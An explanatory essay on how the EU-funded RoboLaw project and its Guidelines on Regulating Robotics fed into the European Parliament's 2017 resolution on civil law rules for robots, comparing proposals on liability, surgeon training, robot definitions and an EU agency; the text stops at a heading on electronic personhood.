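# RoboLaw's influence on the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics

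## What was RoboLaw, and what was Ronald Leenes's part in it?

RoboLaw was a European research project on how law and ethics should deal with robots. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers worked on it from 2012 to 2014, and the European Union provided most of the funding. Its final document, the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics", came out on 22 September 2014. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose civil law rules on robotics. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who led Parliament's work on the resolution, said in an interview in Robohub's *A European perspective on robot law* that RoboLaw's outcome had "laid the cornerstone" for that work.

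The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa ran RoboLaw, with the private lawyer Erica Palmerini as coordinator. Its partners were Tilburg University, the University of Reading and the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Humboldt University in Berlin also did early work on human enhancement. The project ran from 1 March 2012 to 30 June 2014, according to Tilburg University's short project record, *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*. *The Economist*, in an article republished by Robohub as *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), put the cost at €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) describes RoboLaw as the first project devoted entirely to law and robotics to be funded by the Commission's research programmes.

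Demand for RoboLaw came partly from the people who build robots. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, researchers and manufacturers complained that they could not judge their risks and duties until somebody had worked out how the law applied to their machines. The project's members therefore asked whether existing legal frameworks were adequate for robots, and how robots affect the norms and values that Europeans want to keep. They planned to produce guidelines for European policy makers and, above all, regulatory proposals for the Commission. The Commission drafts EU legislation, and Parliament can only ask it to do so.

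Before writing any proposals, the RoboLaw researchers surveyed existing law, working through test cases under the rules of countries including Italy, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. They found no regulation specific to robots in the countries they examined. Between June 2013 and January 2014, they also held three meetings with outsiders, including insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots, and associations of cyborgs (people with technology built into their bodies).

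### Who wrote the Guidelines

Palmerini edited the Guidelines. The work was divided by the four kinds of robot that the members had picked as case studies. The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) studied the ethics and law of self-driving cars. Pisa and Munich studied surgical robots, and Pisa alone studied robotic prostheses and care robots, which help elderly or disabled people with daily tasks.

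Three of the four belong to health care. The members favoured this field because Europe's population was ageing and carers were running short. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes a right to health care, and the EU treaties give the Union a role in public health, so a health care proposal had stronger legal support than most.

Ronald Leenes is a professor at TILT. His field is regulation by technology, which means steering people's behaviour through the design of the things they use. According to his Tilburg University profile, he directed the institute from September 2015 to February 2022, after RoboLaw had ended. The most direct evidence of his part in the Guidelines is the 2017 article, in which he and five other members, including Bert-Jaap Koops, who was also at Tilburg, wrote that "we developed" them.

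That statement comes from the team as a whole and doesn't show who drafted what. In their footnotes, Leenes and colleagues credit the chapter on self-driving cars to Maurice Schellekens and the one on prostheses to Andrea Bertolini, a private lawyer in Pisa. Bertolini and Palmerini wrote "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe" (the workshop paper) for a workshop of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, and it appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, a collection by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014). In it, they credit earlier pages on prostheses to Pericle Salvini, of Pisa's biorobotics institute, and two co-authors. Having several contributors to one chapter would fit the members' method, described in Robohub's *RoboLaw*, of setting out the technical peculiarities of each kind of robot before turning to the ethical and legal implications.

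Leenes is therefore a "co-author" only in a loose sense. He was on the team that produced the Guidelines, and his institute supplied the study of self-driving cars, but none of these credits is for a chapter of his own.

Tilburg also hosted workshops on human enhancement in November 2012 and on robots and human values in April 2013. Its other research included *Robotic technologies and fundamental rights* (2013), in which Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues examined how robots might affect Europe's constitutional rights. In 2014, Leenes and Federica Lucivero, another RoboLaw member, published an article on how the law can regulate robots through their design.

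### The legal starting point

Much of RoboLaw's work concerns who pays when a robot hurts someone. Under fault liability, a person pays if they could have foreseen and avoided the harm. For example, the owner of a delivery robot would clearly have to pay if they ignored a warning about its brakes and the brakes then failed and someone was hurt.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 made producers strictly liable for damage from defective products, meaning that victims could claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. They still had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This can be hard with a robot, because the cause of an accident may lie in the hardware, in software that has kept learning since the sale, in a sensor, in the surroundings, or in a combination of these.

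A no-fault scheme removes most of that burden. The victim claims from a fund or an insurer and has to show only that the scheme covers that kind of accident, without proving fault or a defect. Bertolini and Palmerini call New Zealand's scheme the most comprehensive and mention smaller ones in Sweden and France. Victims get their money sooner and less of it goes on litigation, though the awards are normally lower. Another common worry is moral hazard, that people take less care when a fund will pay.

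Legal personality, by contrast, is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, for instance to own property or make a contract. Companies have it, but robots had it in none of the countries that the RoboLaw members studied. The law there treated robots as tools and held human beings responsible for what they did. A legislature could in theory grant robots legal personality, since the law determines who counts as a legal person. It would then have to decide how a robot registers, how it acquires property, and who represents it in court. Bertolini and Palmerini mentioned the possibility of legal personality for personal robots, by analogy with the corporation.

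### The functional approach

The members called their method functional. They judged rules by their effects on safety, compensation, innovation and rights, one type of robot at a time.

The workshop paper's analysis of an artificial hand is an example of this approach. It begins with existing law, the 1985 directive, under which the producer pays if the hand is defective. It then considers incentives. A wearer may use the hand to hold a glass or drive a car, so the same malfunction can break a glass or cause a serious crash. The producer cannot estimate its eventual liability, an insurer would struggle to price the risk, and a firm might decide not to make the hand at all.

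Whether that outcome is bad depends on how much society wants the product, and fundamental rights bear on that judgment. Bertolini and Palmerini had a strong argument in the case of prostheses, because the EU had ratified the United Nations convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which obliges its parties to promote assistive technology. They considered changing the rule only after making this argument, and only for prostheses.

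Fundamental rights can be a reason to build a robot or a reason not to. A care robot, for example, may let an old person live independently but may also leave that person isolated. Bertolini and Palmerini thought that if a robot threatened dignity, privacy or health, and neither careful design nor information for users could prevent the harm, the responsible course was not to build it, and that a ban or moratorium might reinforce this.

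This method depends on claims about incentives, and RoboLaw's evidence for those was mixed. Leenes and colleagues cite American research that found no measurable effect of product liability on product safety. They also report that after the US Congress limited the liability of small-aircraft manufacturers in 1994, accidents fell because pilots took more care. Both findings support the idea that a legislature can relax producers' liability without making products more dangerous.

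It is less clear that liability was holding European producers back. The same authors note that few people in many member states had sued under product liability rules, which gives little reason to think producers feared the courts. They also report that in October 2015 the head of Volvo's car business promised to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, and that other car makers followed. The Tilburg study of self-driving cars found only that a chilling effect on the market was "a distinct possibility", in the words of CORDIS.

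### No single law of robots

The method implies that Europe does not need a single body of law for robots. It also implies that a robot's autonomy, its ability to work without human control, is not in itself a reason for new rules. Both conclusions matter for any comparison with the resolution.

Bertolini and Palmerini argue that machines with the same technical trait can differ in almost everything that matters legally. A vacuum cleaner and a driverless car can both run unattended, but the vacuum cleaner raises no legal problem worth a legislator's time. The car might reduce road deaths, give children and disabled people a new freedom to travel, and change how cities look, and until the technology matures nobody can be sure how to divide responsibility between the driver and the producer. Machines with little technology in common can also raise the same legal question. With both a driverless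 car and an artificial hand, someone has to decide who pays for a malfunction, though the best answer may differ between them.

The word "robot", which came from science fiction, is of little use to a legislator. RoboLaw's members preferred to classify each machine along five dimensions: what it is made of, how autonomous it is, what task it does, where it works and how it interacts with people. When Leenes and colleagues looked for a feature common to all robots, they settled on programmability, and accepted that a traffic light would then qualify. A statute based on that definition would cover many things that nobody wants to regulate afresh. The members wanted new, closely tailored rules for some robots, and expected that a sensible adaptation of existing law would be enough for others.

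The members saw autonomy as a cause of particular problems in particular machines, but they rejected the inference that a robot needs its own law because it is autonomous. Leenes and colleagues argue that it is the "social desirability" of an application, a matter for political decision, that calls for a change in the rules. But they also open their article by naming autonomy as the feature that makes robotics worth a regulator's attention at all. In the workshop paper, Bertolini and Palmerini warn that a care robot with some autonomy may behave in ways that an impaired user cannot control. The less control a person has over a machine, the harder it is to trace damage back to anyone's conduct, and the members recognised this as a source of legal uncertainty that legislatures might have to address.

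### The 2017 article

The article that Leenes led is the most accessible account of this work, and he and his co-authors present it as the project's main conclusions. They organise it around four dilemmas: how law can keep up with technology, how to encourage innovation while protecting people, whether regulators should follow social norms or try to shift them, and how far it is legitimate to control behaviour through design. The pages on liability closely follow the workshop paper, in places almost word for word.

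The published Leenes article cannot have influenced the resolution, because it went online on 23 March 2017, five weeks after the vote. Its content was older, though. Battaglia (2016) had summarised the findings with colleagues in *RoboLaw*, and a draft of the article was among the project's deliverables when the members expected the journal to print it in 2015.

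## How did RoboLaw's ideas reach the Legal Affairs Committee?

RoboLaw's findings reached Parliament at a workshop on 24 September 2014, two days after the Guidelines were released. The Legal Affairs Committee, which is responsible for civil law and for ethical questions about new technologies, had asked for the workshop at the start of a five-year parliamentary term to give members an overview of the committee's work. The papers collected for that afternoon (Heusel and colleagues) covered five topics, including robotics.

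The workshop paper gave the committee reasons to act soon. Bertolini and Palmerini argued that some robots might arrive much earlier than expected, that early policy choices would be hard to reverse, and that other countries were already regulating. They also warned that very strict rules would not keep robots out of Europe, because foreign companies would develop them under other rules and sell them there later, when it was too late for Europeans to influence the design.

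Both authors worked in Pisa. Bertolini wrote the chapters on liability and technical standards, and Palmerini wrote those on the EU's role, fundamental rights and human enhancement, as well as the pages on health care. Tilburg had studied driverless-car liability for RoboLaw, but the committee read about it in a chapter by Bertolini. Leenes was not an author, and any influence he had at this stage came through the joint project.

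Delvaux entered Parliament in 2014, after teaching classics and holding several ministerial posts in Luxembourg. In a July 2016 interview with Robohub, she said she had learned about RoboLaw "in a workshop in autumn 2014". She didn't say which workshop, but it was probably the committee's own. Her account is the best evidence that she knew of RoboLaw before she wrote the draft report, and the date of the workshop paper supports it.

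### The working group

On 20 January 2015, four months after the workshop, the committee decided to set up a working group, chaired by Delvaux, on the legal questions raised by robotics and artificial intelligence. Bertolini's summer school in Pisa, the Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School, later wrote that his appearance in September 2014 had "triggered an intense political debate" which led to the working group (*Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics*, 2016).

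This claim needs some caution because the school was advertising its own professor. Delvaux's account supports part of it, since she said she learned of RoboLaw through the workshop, but it doesn't show why the other members wanted a working group. In an April 2015 interview with Parliament's press service (EuropaWire, 2015), she gave several reasons for new legislation, including common standards, liability, data protection and hacking. She also pointed to ambitious projects in the United States, China, Korea and Japan, but did not mention RoboLaw.

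Some of what she said in that interview resembles the workshop paper. She found it "very difficult" to define a robot and said the group would have to deal with one type at a time, which is close to RoboLaw's functional approach. She feared that without a legal framework, robots from outside would invade the European market. She also thought automation might bring some production back to Europe, and Bertolini and Palmerini had made the same point.

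These parallels suggest that RoboLaw had some influence, but they are weak evidence. Bertolini and Palmerini took the point about production from a 2013 McKinsey Global Institute report, which anyone in Brussels could have read. Others also worried about foreign competition. The idea of taking one type of robot at a time is more distinctive, though a politician dealing with drones, surgical robots and vacuum cleaners might well have thought of it independently.

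The working group had members from every political group in Parliament. It met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and took advice from stakeholders, scientists and lawyers, according to *Civil law rules on robotics*, a briefing by Parliament's research service (Manko, 2017). The group's official page, the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes exchanges with experts "from many fields" but names none of them, so it doesn't show whether Leenes attended a meeting.

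### The hearing and the draft report

Bertolini, a RoboLaw member, certainly did return to the committee. He spoke about liability models and risk management at its public hearing on robotics on 21 April 2016. A Parliament article on the hearing, republished by EACCNY as *Rise of the robots*, quotes him alongside a Warsaw lawyer, a professor from Gothenburg and a researcher from Oxford, but doesn't mention Leenes.

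Bertolini told the committee that Europe should set up a robotics agency to develop technical standards. Less than six weeks later, on 31 May, Delvaux published the draft report, which proposed an EU agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. Bertolini may have influenced the proposal, but at the time of the hearing Delvaux was already writing the report and the committee expected to vote on it by the end of May, so she may have settled on an agency before he spoke. She also wanted a broader body, staffed by lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers. In 2014, Bertolini had been content to leave standards to existing bodies such as the European standards organisations, so the agency looks more like his later view than a RoboLaw recommendation.

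Bertolini's other subject, risk management, also appeared in the committee's final text. Manko explains that the committee offered two possible bases for liability, strict liability and a risk-management approach, which would hold liable a person who had been able to minimise the risk. The shared phrase is a closer match than a general concern with liability would be. But risk management is a common term in business and insurance, and Bertolini was presenting his own research almost two years after RoboLaw had ended.

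Delvaux's (2016) *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May, is 22 pages long and consists of a proposed resolution, an annex with detailed recommendations and an explanatory statement. When an interviewer asked her about the Guidelines six weeks later, Delvaux readily acknowledged them.

Delvaux made the remark about the cornerstone when her interviewer, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, co-founder of a Peking University initiative called ROBOLAW.ASIA, asked how her draft differed from the Guidelines. She added that it would have been a shame "not to react" to RoboLaw's work. She may have been generous because a sympathetic interviewer had invited her to praise the project, but nobody was better placed to know what had prompted the report, and she had no obvious need to share the credit.

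Her answer is strong evidence that RoboLaw helped to start Parliament's work, but much weaker evidence that any particular clause came from RoboLaw, because Parliament could have reacted to its proposals without adopting them. In the same answer, she said that Parliament wanted to express "its own position".

Delvaux also had help from inside Parliament. In the plenary debate of 15 February 2017, recorded in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), she thanked her colleagues, the secretariat, Parliament's services and "surtout l'équipe STOA" (above all the STOA team). STOA is Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology. Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit had published an expert study in June 2016 on the ethics of robots and other networked machines, covering jobs, privacy, safety and liability. Delvaux did not thank RoboLaw, but she was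 thanking people who had worked with her on the report, and RoboLaw had finished before that work began.

### Other committees and the Nevejans study

The draft changed a good deal before the final vote. Six other committees gave opinions on it: transport, civil liberties, employment, environment and public health, industry, and internal market. Parltrack, a database of Parliament's legislative files, lists 926 amendments in all. At least some of the committees' suggestions went into the text. Cristian-Silviu Buşoi, who wrote the environment committee's opinion, told the plenary that Delvaux had taken up its ideas on medical robots, including the training of health professionals.

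The workshop took place before Delvaux wrote the draft, so a recommendation in the draft could have come directly from the workshop paper. A passage that appears only in the final resolution may instead have come from another committee or from a member who did not know of RoboLaw.

In October 2016 the committee was still gathering advice. It planned a workshop on ethics and regulation with national parliaments for 17 October, according to the European Parliament's draft programme, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That month, the French lawyer Nathalie Nevejans completed the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study the committee had commissioned.

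The Nevejans study could not have brought RoboLaw's ideas into the draft report, because Nevejans was assessing a draft that Delvaux had published more than four months earlier. The study could be mistaken for a source because it has almost the same title as the resolution and the Legal Affairs Committee requested it. Its list of abbreviations includes two French law journals, *Recueil Dalloz* and *Communication Commerce électronique*, which suggests that Nevejans relied at least partly on French legal writing.

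The study could still have affected the final text, but there is little sign that it did. Parliament kept the option of making advanced robots "electronic persons", despite Nevejans's objection. The adopted text puts this off to "the long run", but Delvaux had already said in July, before the study, that such a status could come "later, in a second step", after rules for more urgent cases such as self-driving cars and drones. The many amendments could account for other changes.

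### Article 225 and the votes

Delvaux's report was a request for legislation under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such a request needs a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those voting. The Commission may refuse it but must give its reasons. Any RoboLaw idea that Parliament adopted therefore reached the Commission with political backing but was still some way from becoming law.

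In July 2016, Delvaux expected the committee to vote in October and the full Parliament in January, but both votes came later. The committee approved the text in January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. Delvaux submitted it to the plenary on 27 January as *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017). Parliament debated it on 15 February and voted the next day.

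Parliament's own records give two different results for the vote. Its procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, as does Parltrack. Its press release from the day of the vote (European Parliament, 2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give the same figures as the press release.

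The lower figure is correct. The official minutes, published in Polish as the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list the members by name and record 396 in favour of the whole resolution, 123 against and 85 abstaining. Somebody seems to have copied the other figures from a separate vote held shortly before the final one, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage saying that manufacturers, owners and others could be held strictly liable for what a robot does. The minutes record 138 members against and 20 abstaining in that vote, the same numbers as in the procedure file.

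Parliament had 751 seats, so a request under Article 225 needed 376 votes. The resolution passed with 20 votes to spare, although the procedure file's figures would put the margin at 75. Most of the centre-right European People's Party and nearly all the Socialists voted in favour. Most of the liberals voted against, and most of the European Conservatives and Reformists abstained.

Delvaux was unhappy with the text that passed. Agence Europe reported that she blamed a "coalition of the right" on Twitter for refusing an open debate. Members had rejected the idea of a universal basic income, which she had wanted Parliament to discuss in case robots made work scarce. None of RoboLaw's four case studies dealt with that subject, so the defeat did not affect the project's proposals.

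In the debate, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had pointed out that EU rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots. He said that the Commission was reviewing the Product Liability Directive and consulting on who should be liable for autonomous systems. He added that Parliament's proposals would need wider consultation and an analysis of their effects before the Commission could decide whether legislation was necessary.

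## Which RoboLaw recommendations did the resolution take up, and which did it change?

Neither Delvaux's draft report nor the resolution names RoboLaw, so tracing its influence on a particular clause requires comparing the wording. Parliament did cite STOA's study of robot ethics as a basis for the resolution, and in recital W it credited its Scientific Foresight Unit with help on the ethical charter in the annex.

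The best text for the comparison is Bertolini and Palmerini's workshop paper in the collection by Heusel and colleagues. They based much of it on the Guidelines, whose chapters they cite by page. The project's summary on CORDIS adds findings from RoboLaw's earlier survey of existing law.

| Subject | Draft report | Resolution | Relation to RoboLaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons' qualifications | Para 17 | Para 33 | Taken up almost word for word, without the certificate |
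| Description of existing liability law | Recital U | Recital AD | Taken up from the legal survey |
| Recording devices | None | Para 12 | Similar idea, wider scope |
| Voluntary code of conduct | Para 6, annex | Para 11, annex | Similar idea, different content |
| Human enhancement | Para 18 | Paras 36–40 | Same concern, narrower request |
| Who pays for harm | Paras 26–31, annex | Paras 52–59, annex | Changed |
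| Common definition of smart robots | Para 1, annex | Para 1, annex | Reversed |
| Register of advanced robots | Para 2, annex | Para 2, annex | Mostly new |
| EU agency | Paras 8–9 | Paras 16–17 | New |
| Asimov's laws | Recital L | Recital T | New |
| Company reports on robots, basic income | Para 23, annex | None | New, then dropped |

### Surgeons and existing law

The recommendation on surgeons matches the resolution most closely. RoboLaw's researchers had learned from interviews that any doctor could operate with a robot if the hospital had one, even without training. In the United States, many lawsuits accused Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, of failing to train surgeons properly. EU rules on medical devices covered the machine's safety but not the user's skill.

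Bertolini therefore wanted the EU to define the "minimal professional requirements that the surgeon must show" before using a robot. In paragraph 17 of her draft, Delvaux called for "minimum professional requirements that a surgeon must meet". Bertolini had also written that training would secure "the highest degree of professional competence" and protect the patient's health. Delvaux gave the same two reasons, the first in the same words. Two such close matches on such a narrow subject are unlikely to be a coincidence. The passage cannot have come from the environment committee, which contributed its ideas on training health professionals later, in response to a draft that already contained the passage.

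Delvaux left out the practical arrangements for certifying surgeons. Bertolini had proposed a European certificate that surgeons would earn through lectures, simulator training, taking part in operations and a final exam. They would keep it up through refresher courses. He also made the single-market argument that if one country set its own requirements, surgeons from other countries might not be able to practise fully there. Parliament kept the call for minimum requirements but did not say who should test surgeons. It added that a human surgeon must always plan the treatment and make the final decision to carry it out.

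Recital U of the draft report has an even longer match with RoboLaw's survey of existing law, as summarised on CORDIS, in a passage that makes no recommendations. Both texts say that robots themselves cannot be liable "for acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties". Both then say that manufacturers, owners or users can be liable if they could have foreseen and avoided the robot's behaviour. Finally, both say that these parties can also be strictly liable, and give the same two examples: when the law classes the robot as a dangerous object and when product liability rules apply.

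The draft's paragraph on intellectual property has a similar origin. Both texts say that no intellectual property rules deal with robotics in particular, but that "existing legal regimes and doctrines" can cover it. RoboLaw's researchers had also found it unclear how the copyright test of an "own intellectual creation" applied to works made by computers, and Delvaux asked the Commission to draw up criteria for applying the test to such works.

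Whoever drafted these passages almost certainly had RoboLaw's text, or something copied from it, in front of them. The CORDIS summary doesn't say who wrote the survey, so the match is evidence that the project influenced the passages, but not that Leenes or Tilburg in particular did. Parliament later dropped the copyright request and kept the liability passage, without the two examples, as recital AD.

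### Recorders, codes and enhancement

Other recommendations correspond more loosely to parts of the resolution. In the workshop paper, Bertolini proposed giving patients, on request, the da Vinci surgical robot's record of the commands it received during their operation, which hospitals and patients normally couldn't see. He also suggested requiring recording devices ("black boxes") in personal care robots, because users would otherwise struggle to prove that a machine had malfunctioned.

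In paragraph 12 of the resolution, Parliament called for every advanced robot to have a black box that records each transaction and the logic behind the machine's decisions. The draft did not include this requirement. Its closest provisions were access to source code for accident investigations and a request that designers build in tracing tools. The purpose of the black box also widened, from providing evidence in compensation claims, as in RoboLaw, to helping people understand automated decisions that affect them, which the resolution treats as a general principle. Because the idea was added after the draft, and black boxes are familiar from aircraft, it may not have come from RoboLaw.

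Palmerini suggested a voluntary code modelled on the Commission's 2008 code for nanotechnology research. She thought a robot built to such a code should count as safe and ethically acceptable, and so as fit for sale throughout the EU, which would make up for the code's lack of legal force. The resolution's charter also contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers, along with a code for research ethics committees and model "licences" for designers and users. Following the engineers' code brings no market advantage, though, and Parliament credited its own Scientific Foresight Unit with helping to write it.

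Palmerini thought that binding EU rules might be necessary, as well as codes, for matters such as liability, privacy, safety standards and professional qualifications. She pointed out that codes are voluntary, and doubted that private standard-setting bodies would put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. In paragraph 51, Parliament similarly asked for a law accompanied by guidelines and codes, though this is a common way to regulate technology.

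Palmerini wanted a public debate, publicly funded research and EU guidelines on human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities beyond the ordinary. She worried about unequal access, discrimination against people who chose to remain unenhanced, and patients crossing borders to escape a national ban. She also expected hospital ethics committees to face decisions about enhancement case by case. Delvaux asked for guidelines on how to set up these committees, a much smaller request than guidelines on enhancement itself.

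Parliament added a call for equal access in paragraph 40, citing Article 4 of the UN disability convention. Bertolini had quoted the same article to justify a more favourable liability regime for prostheses, but Parliament used it only to encourage the development and adoption of assistive technology.

### Who should pay

Liability was the main subject of RoboLaw's proposals and the area where Delvaux departed from them most in practice. Bertolini wanted to separate two functions of product liability, making products safe and compensating people who are hurt. Expert bodies would write detailed safety standards for each class of device and update them often, and producers would have to comply. Compensation could then come from insurance or a fund, and a producer who had met the standards might be partly or wholly protected from lawsuits.

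The remedy depended on the type of robot. For driverless cars, Bertolini suggested that owners buy compulsory insurance for harm to others. Insurers could normally recover what they paid victims from the manufacturer, leaving it almost as exposed as before, so he considered exempting manufacturers of certified cars. Alternatively, victims could claim from their own insurer or a fund by proving only that a driverless car was involved.

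The Tilburg study of driverless cars was more favorable to product liability. According to CORDIS, it found that insurance could reduce any chilling effect while leaving manufacturers with a reason to build safe cars. It also recommended seriously considering the Swedish system, in which victims claim on first-party insurance. *Robot Laws*, a Live Science news report on the Guidelines, likewise says that victims should ideally be compensated through insurance instead of product liability.

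Prostheses have too few users to make an attractive insurance market. Bertolini therefore preferred a no-fault fund that the state would run or subsidise. Producers would contribute through a tax or a share of the sale price, and wearers would give up the right to sue the producer of a certified device.

With surgical robots, he worried that patients would sue the manufacturer even when the surgeon had made the mistake, because they have to prove negligence against a surgeon but only a defect against a manufacturer. He suggested limiting patients' right to sue the manufacturer. They could still sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for the machine's failure, and the hospital could then try to recover its costs from the manufacturer. For care robots, which might do anything from shopping to fetching medicine, he thought it was too early to choose.

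Delvaux proposed a single rule for all "smart robots". Under paragraph 27 of the draft report, a victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. Her rule went further than the 1985 directive, which also requires proof of a defect and which Bertolini already thought might deter useful products. She also proposed compulsory insurance, which producers might have to buy, and a fund for cases that no insurance covered.

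Bertolini's no-fault schemes, like Delvaux's plan, would have spared victims from proving a defect, and both relied on insurance and funds. They differed over what to offer producers. Bertolini was prepared to exempt producers from liability if they met the safety standards, while Delvaux only asked the Commission to explore limited liability for people who paid into a fund, and only for damage to property.

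For harm other than property damage, such as injury, the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, ruled out restricting compensation merely because a machine had caused it, and Parliament kept this rule in paragraph 52. The rule would be hard to reconcile with a no-fault fund for prostheses, because such funds normally pay lower awards.

In paragraph 53 of the final text, Parliament left the central question open, asking the Commission to evaluate whether to apply strict liability or a "risk management approach". Under risk management, the person able to "minimise risks and deal with negative impacts" pays, whether or not that person was careless. With a surgical robot, this might be the hospital. Although Parliament presented the two approaches as alternatives, a law could combine them, because strict liability concerns what a victim has to prove and risk management concerns whom the victim can claim from.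 Delvaux had come close to combining them in recital P of her draft, which suggested a strict liability approach "based on who is best placed to insure".

Some other amendments also brought the text closer to RoboLaw. Compulsory insurance became an option for "specific categories of robots", where relevant and necessary, and paragraph 57 called for an insurance system that took account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. But the annex, which set out what the Commission's proposal should contain, kept the draft's broader wording on producers' insurance. It is hard to say how much Bertolini influenced these changes. He had spoken to the committee about risk management in April 2016, but Delvaux still chose strict liability the following month, and the change came only with the amendments.

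Parliament also changed an idea that has no parallel in the workshop paper. Delvaux wanted other parties to bear less responsibility as a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn increased, and the robot's "teacher" to bear more the longer its education lasted. Under paragraph 56, greater autonomy instead increases the trainer's responsibility. Parliament added that, at least for now, a human and not a robot must be responsible.

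### What counts as a robot

Parliament asked the Commission for common EU definitions of smart autonomous robots and related systems, although RoboLaw had advised against this. A smart robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, have "at least a minor physical support" and not be alive. The ability to learn was optional.

In the workshop paper, Bertolini had rejected autonomy as a test of what counts as a robot, because some robots lack it and a cash machine also works unattended. He offered a description only for convenience, under which a robot may have a body or be intangible, like a computer program. His list of robots that the law might have to deal with included "softbots", or software agents, which the resolution's requirement of physical support excludes.

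This exclusion is hard to reconcile with recital AG, where Parliament warned that existing contract law could not handle machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. Software can do all of that without a body. The physical criterion makes more sense for injuries, which usually involve a machine that moves, although the fault may still lie in software that somebody else supplied.

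RoboLaw's researchers had themselves used a working definition for their survey of existing law. They defined robots as constructed systems with "both physical and mental agency" that were not alive "in the biological sense", and they included softbots in the field. Parliament's criterion on life, which was not in the draft, also uses the phrase "in the biological sense". But the researchers needed a definition only to decide what to study, whereas Parliament wanted one to help decide which machines new rules would cover.

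The bigger disagreement was over autonomy, which RoboLaw's members had denied is in itself a reason for new rules. Delvaux argued in recital S of her draft that the more autonomous robots become, the less the law can treat them as tools, which makes the ordinary liability rules insufficient. Parliament softened this, stating only that autonomy raises the question of whether those rules are sufficient. But a few lines later it kept her statement that traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions.

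Delvaux had a practical reason to want a definition, because a general liability rule has to apply to an identifiable group of machines. RoboLaw could do without one by proposing rules for specific technologies, such as driverless cars or prostheses. Nevejans also had doubts about the draft's terms, and her European Parliament study has separate sections on the limits of "autonomous robot" and "smart robot".

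Parliament kept part of the functional approach. The resolution has separate passages on vehicles, drones, care robots, medical robots and human enhancement, and four of those five subjects overlap with RoboLaw's research. Delvaux explained in her draft that each should have its own rules. She treated robots as one group mainly on liability.

### Additions

Several prominent parts of the resolution have little or no basis in RoboLaw's work. Recital T includes the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, under which a robot may not harm a human being and must obey orders. Parliament directed them at designers, producers and operators because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. An October 2014 article on Robohub explained that RoboLaw had not tried to develop or replace Asimov's laws. But RoboLaw's researchers had noticed the same technical difficulty, writing in the CORDIS summary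 that research on artificial intelligence and law had shown the limits of putting rules, especially vague ones, into code.

Registration is a less clear case. Delvaux wanted an EU register so that people could trace advanced robots, and she suggested linking each robot to its compensation fund through a registration number. RoboLaw's researchers had discussed registration, but only as something a legislature would have to arrange if it gave robots legal personality, not as a recommendation.

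RoboLaw did not propose the agency either, although Bertolini supported one in 2016. Delvaux's draft called for the agency to be created, but Parliament only asked the Commission to consider it. Parliament also corrected an inconsistency in the draft, which had asked for an agency with "a proper budget" but stated that the proposal would have no financial implications.

Delvaux's plans on work and tax went furthest beyond RoboLaw. She wanted companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by replacing staff, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. Bertolini had discussed automation's effect on jobs and incomes, but he suggested investing in higher education. Parliament dropped the disclosure rules and the basic income proposal, and kept only requests to monitor employment and study the future of social security.

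Under a late addition to the annex, legislators should consult "a European-wide research and development project dedicated to robotics and neuroscience" before deciding on liability. This description does not fit RoboLaw, which was a project on law and ethics and had already ended, though readers could easily mistake it for a reference to RoboLaw.

### What became of the liability request

In its 2017 reply to Parliament, the Commission accepted that liability for robots needed to be examined, but it did not promise the directive Parliament had requested and never proposed one.

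The Legal Affairs Committee later asked Bertolini for a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which came out in July 2020. The study again argued against a single definition and for separate rules for each class of application. It also developed the risk-management approach, arguing that the law should identify in advance the party best able to control a risk and insure against it, and make that party strictly liable, so that the victim has one obvious person to claim from. That party could then spread the cost through insurance or prices, or recover it from others in the chain.

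In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

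A new Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Producers remain strictly liable, and the burden of proof still normally falls on the victim. But a court can order a producer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive has no special regime for robots and no exemption for producers of prostheses or surgical robots. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a producer's liability no longer depends on whether something needs a body to count as a robot.

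## Did "electronic personhood" come from RoboLaw, and how was the resolution received?

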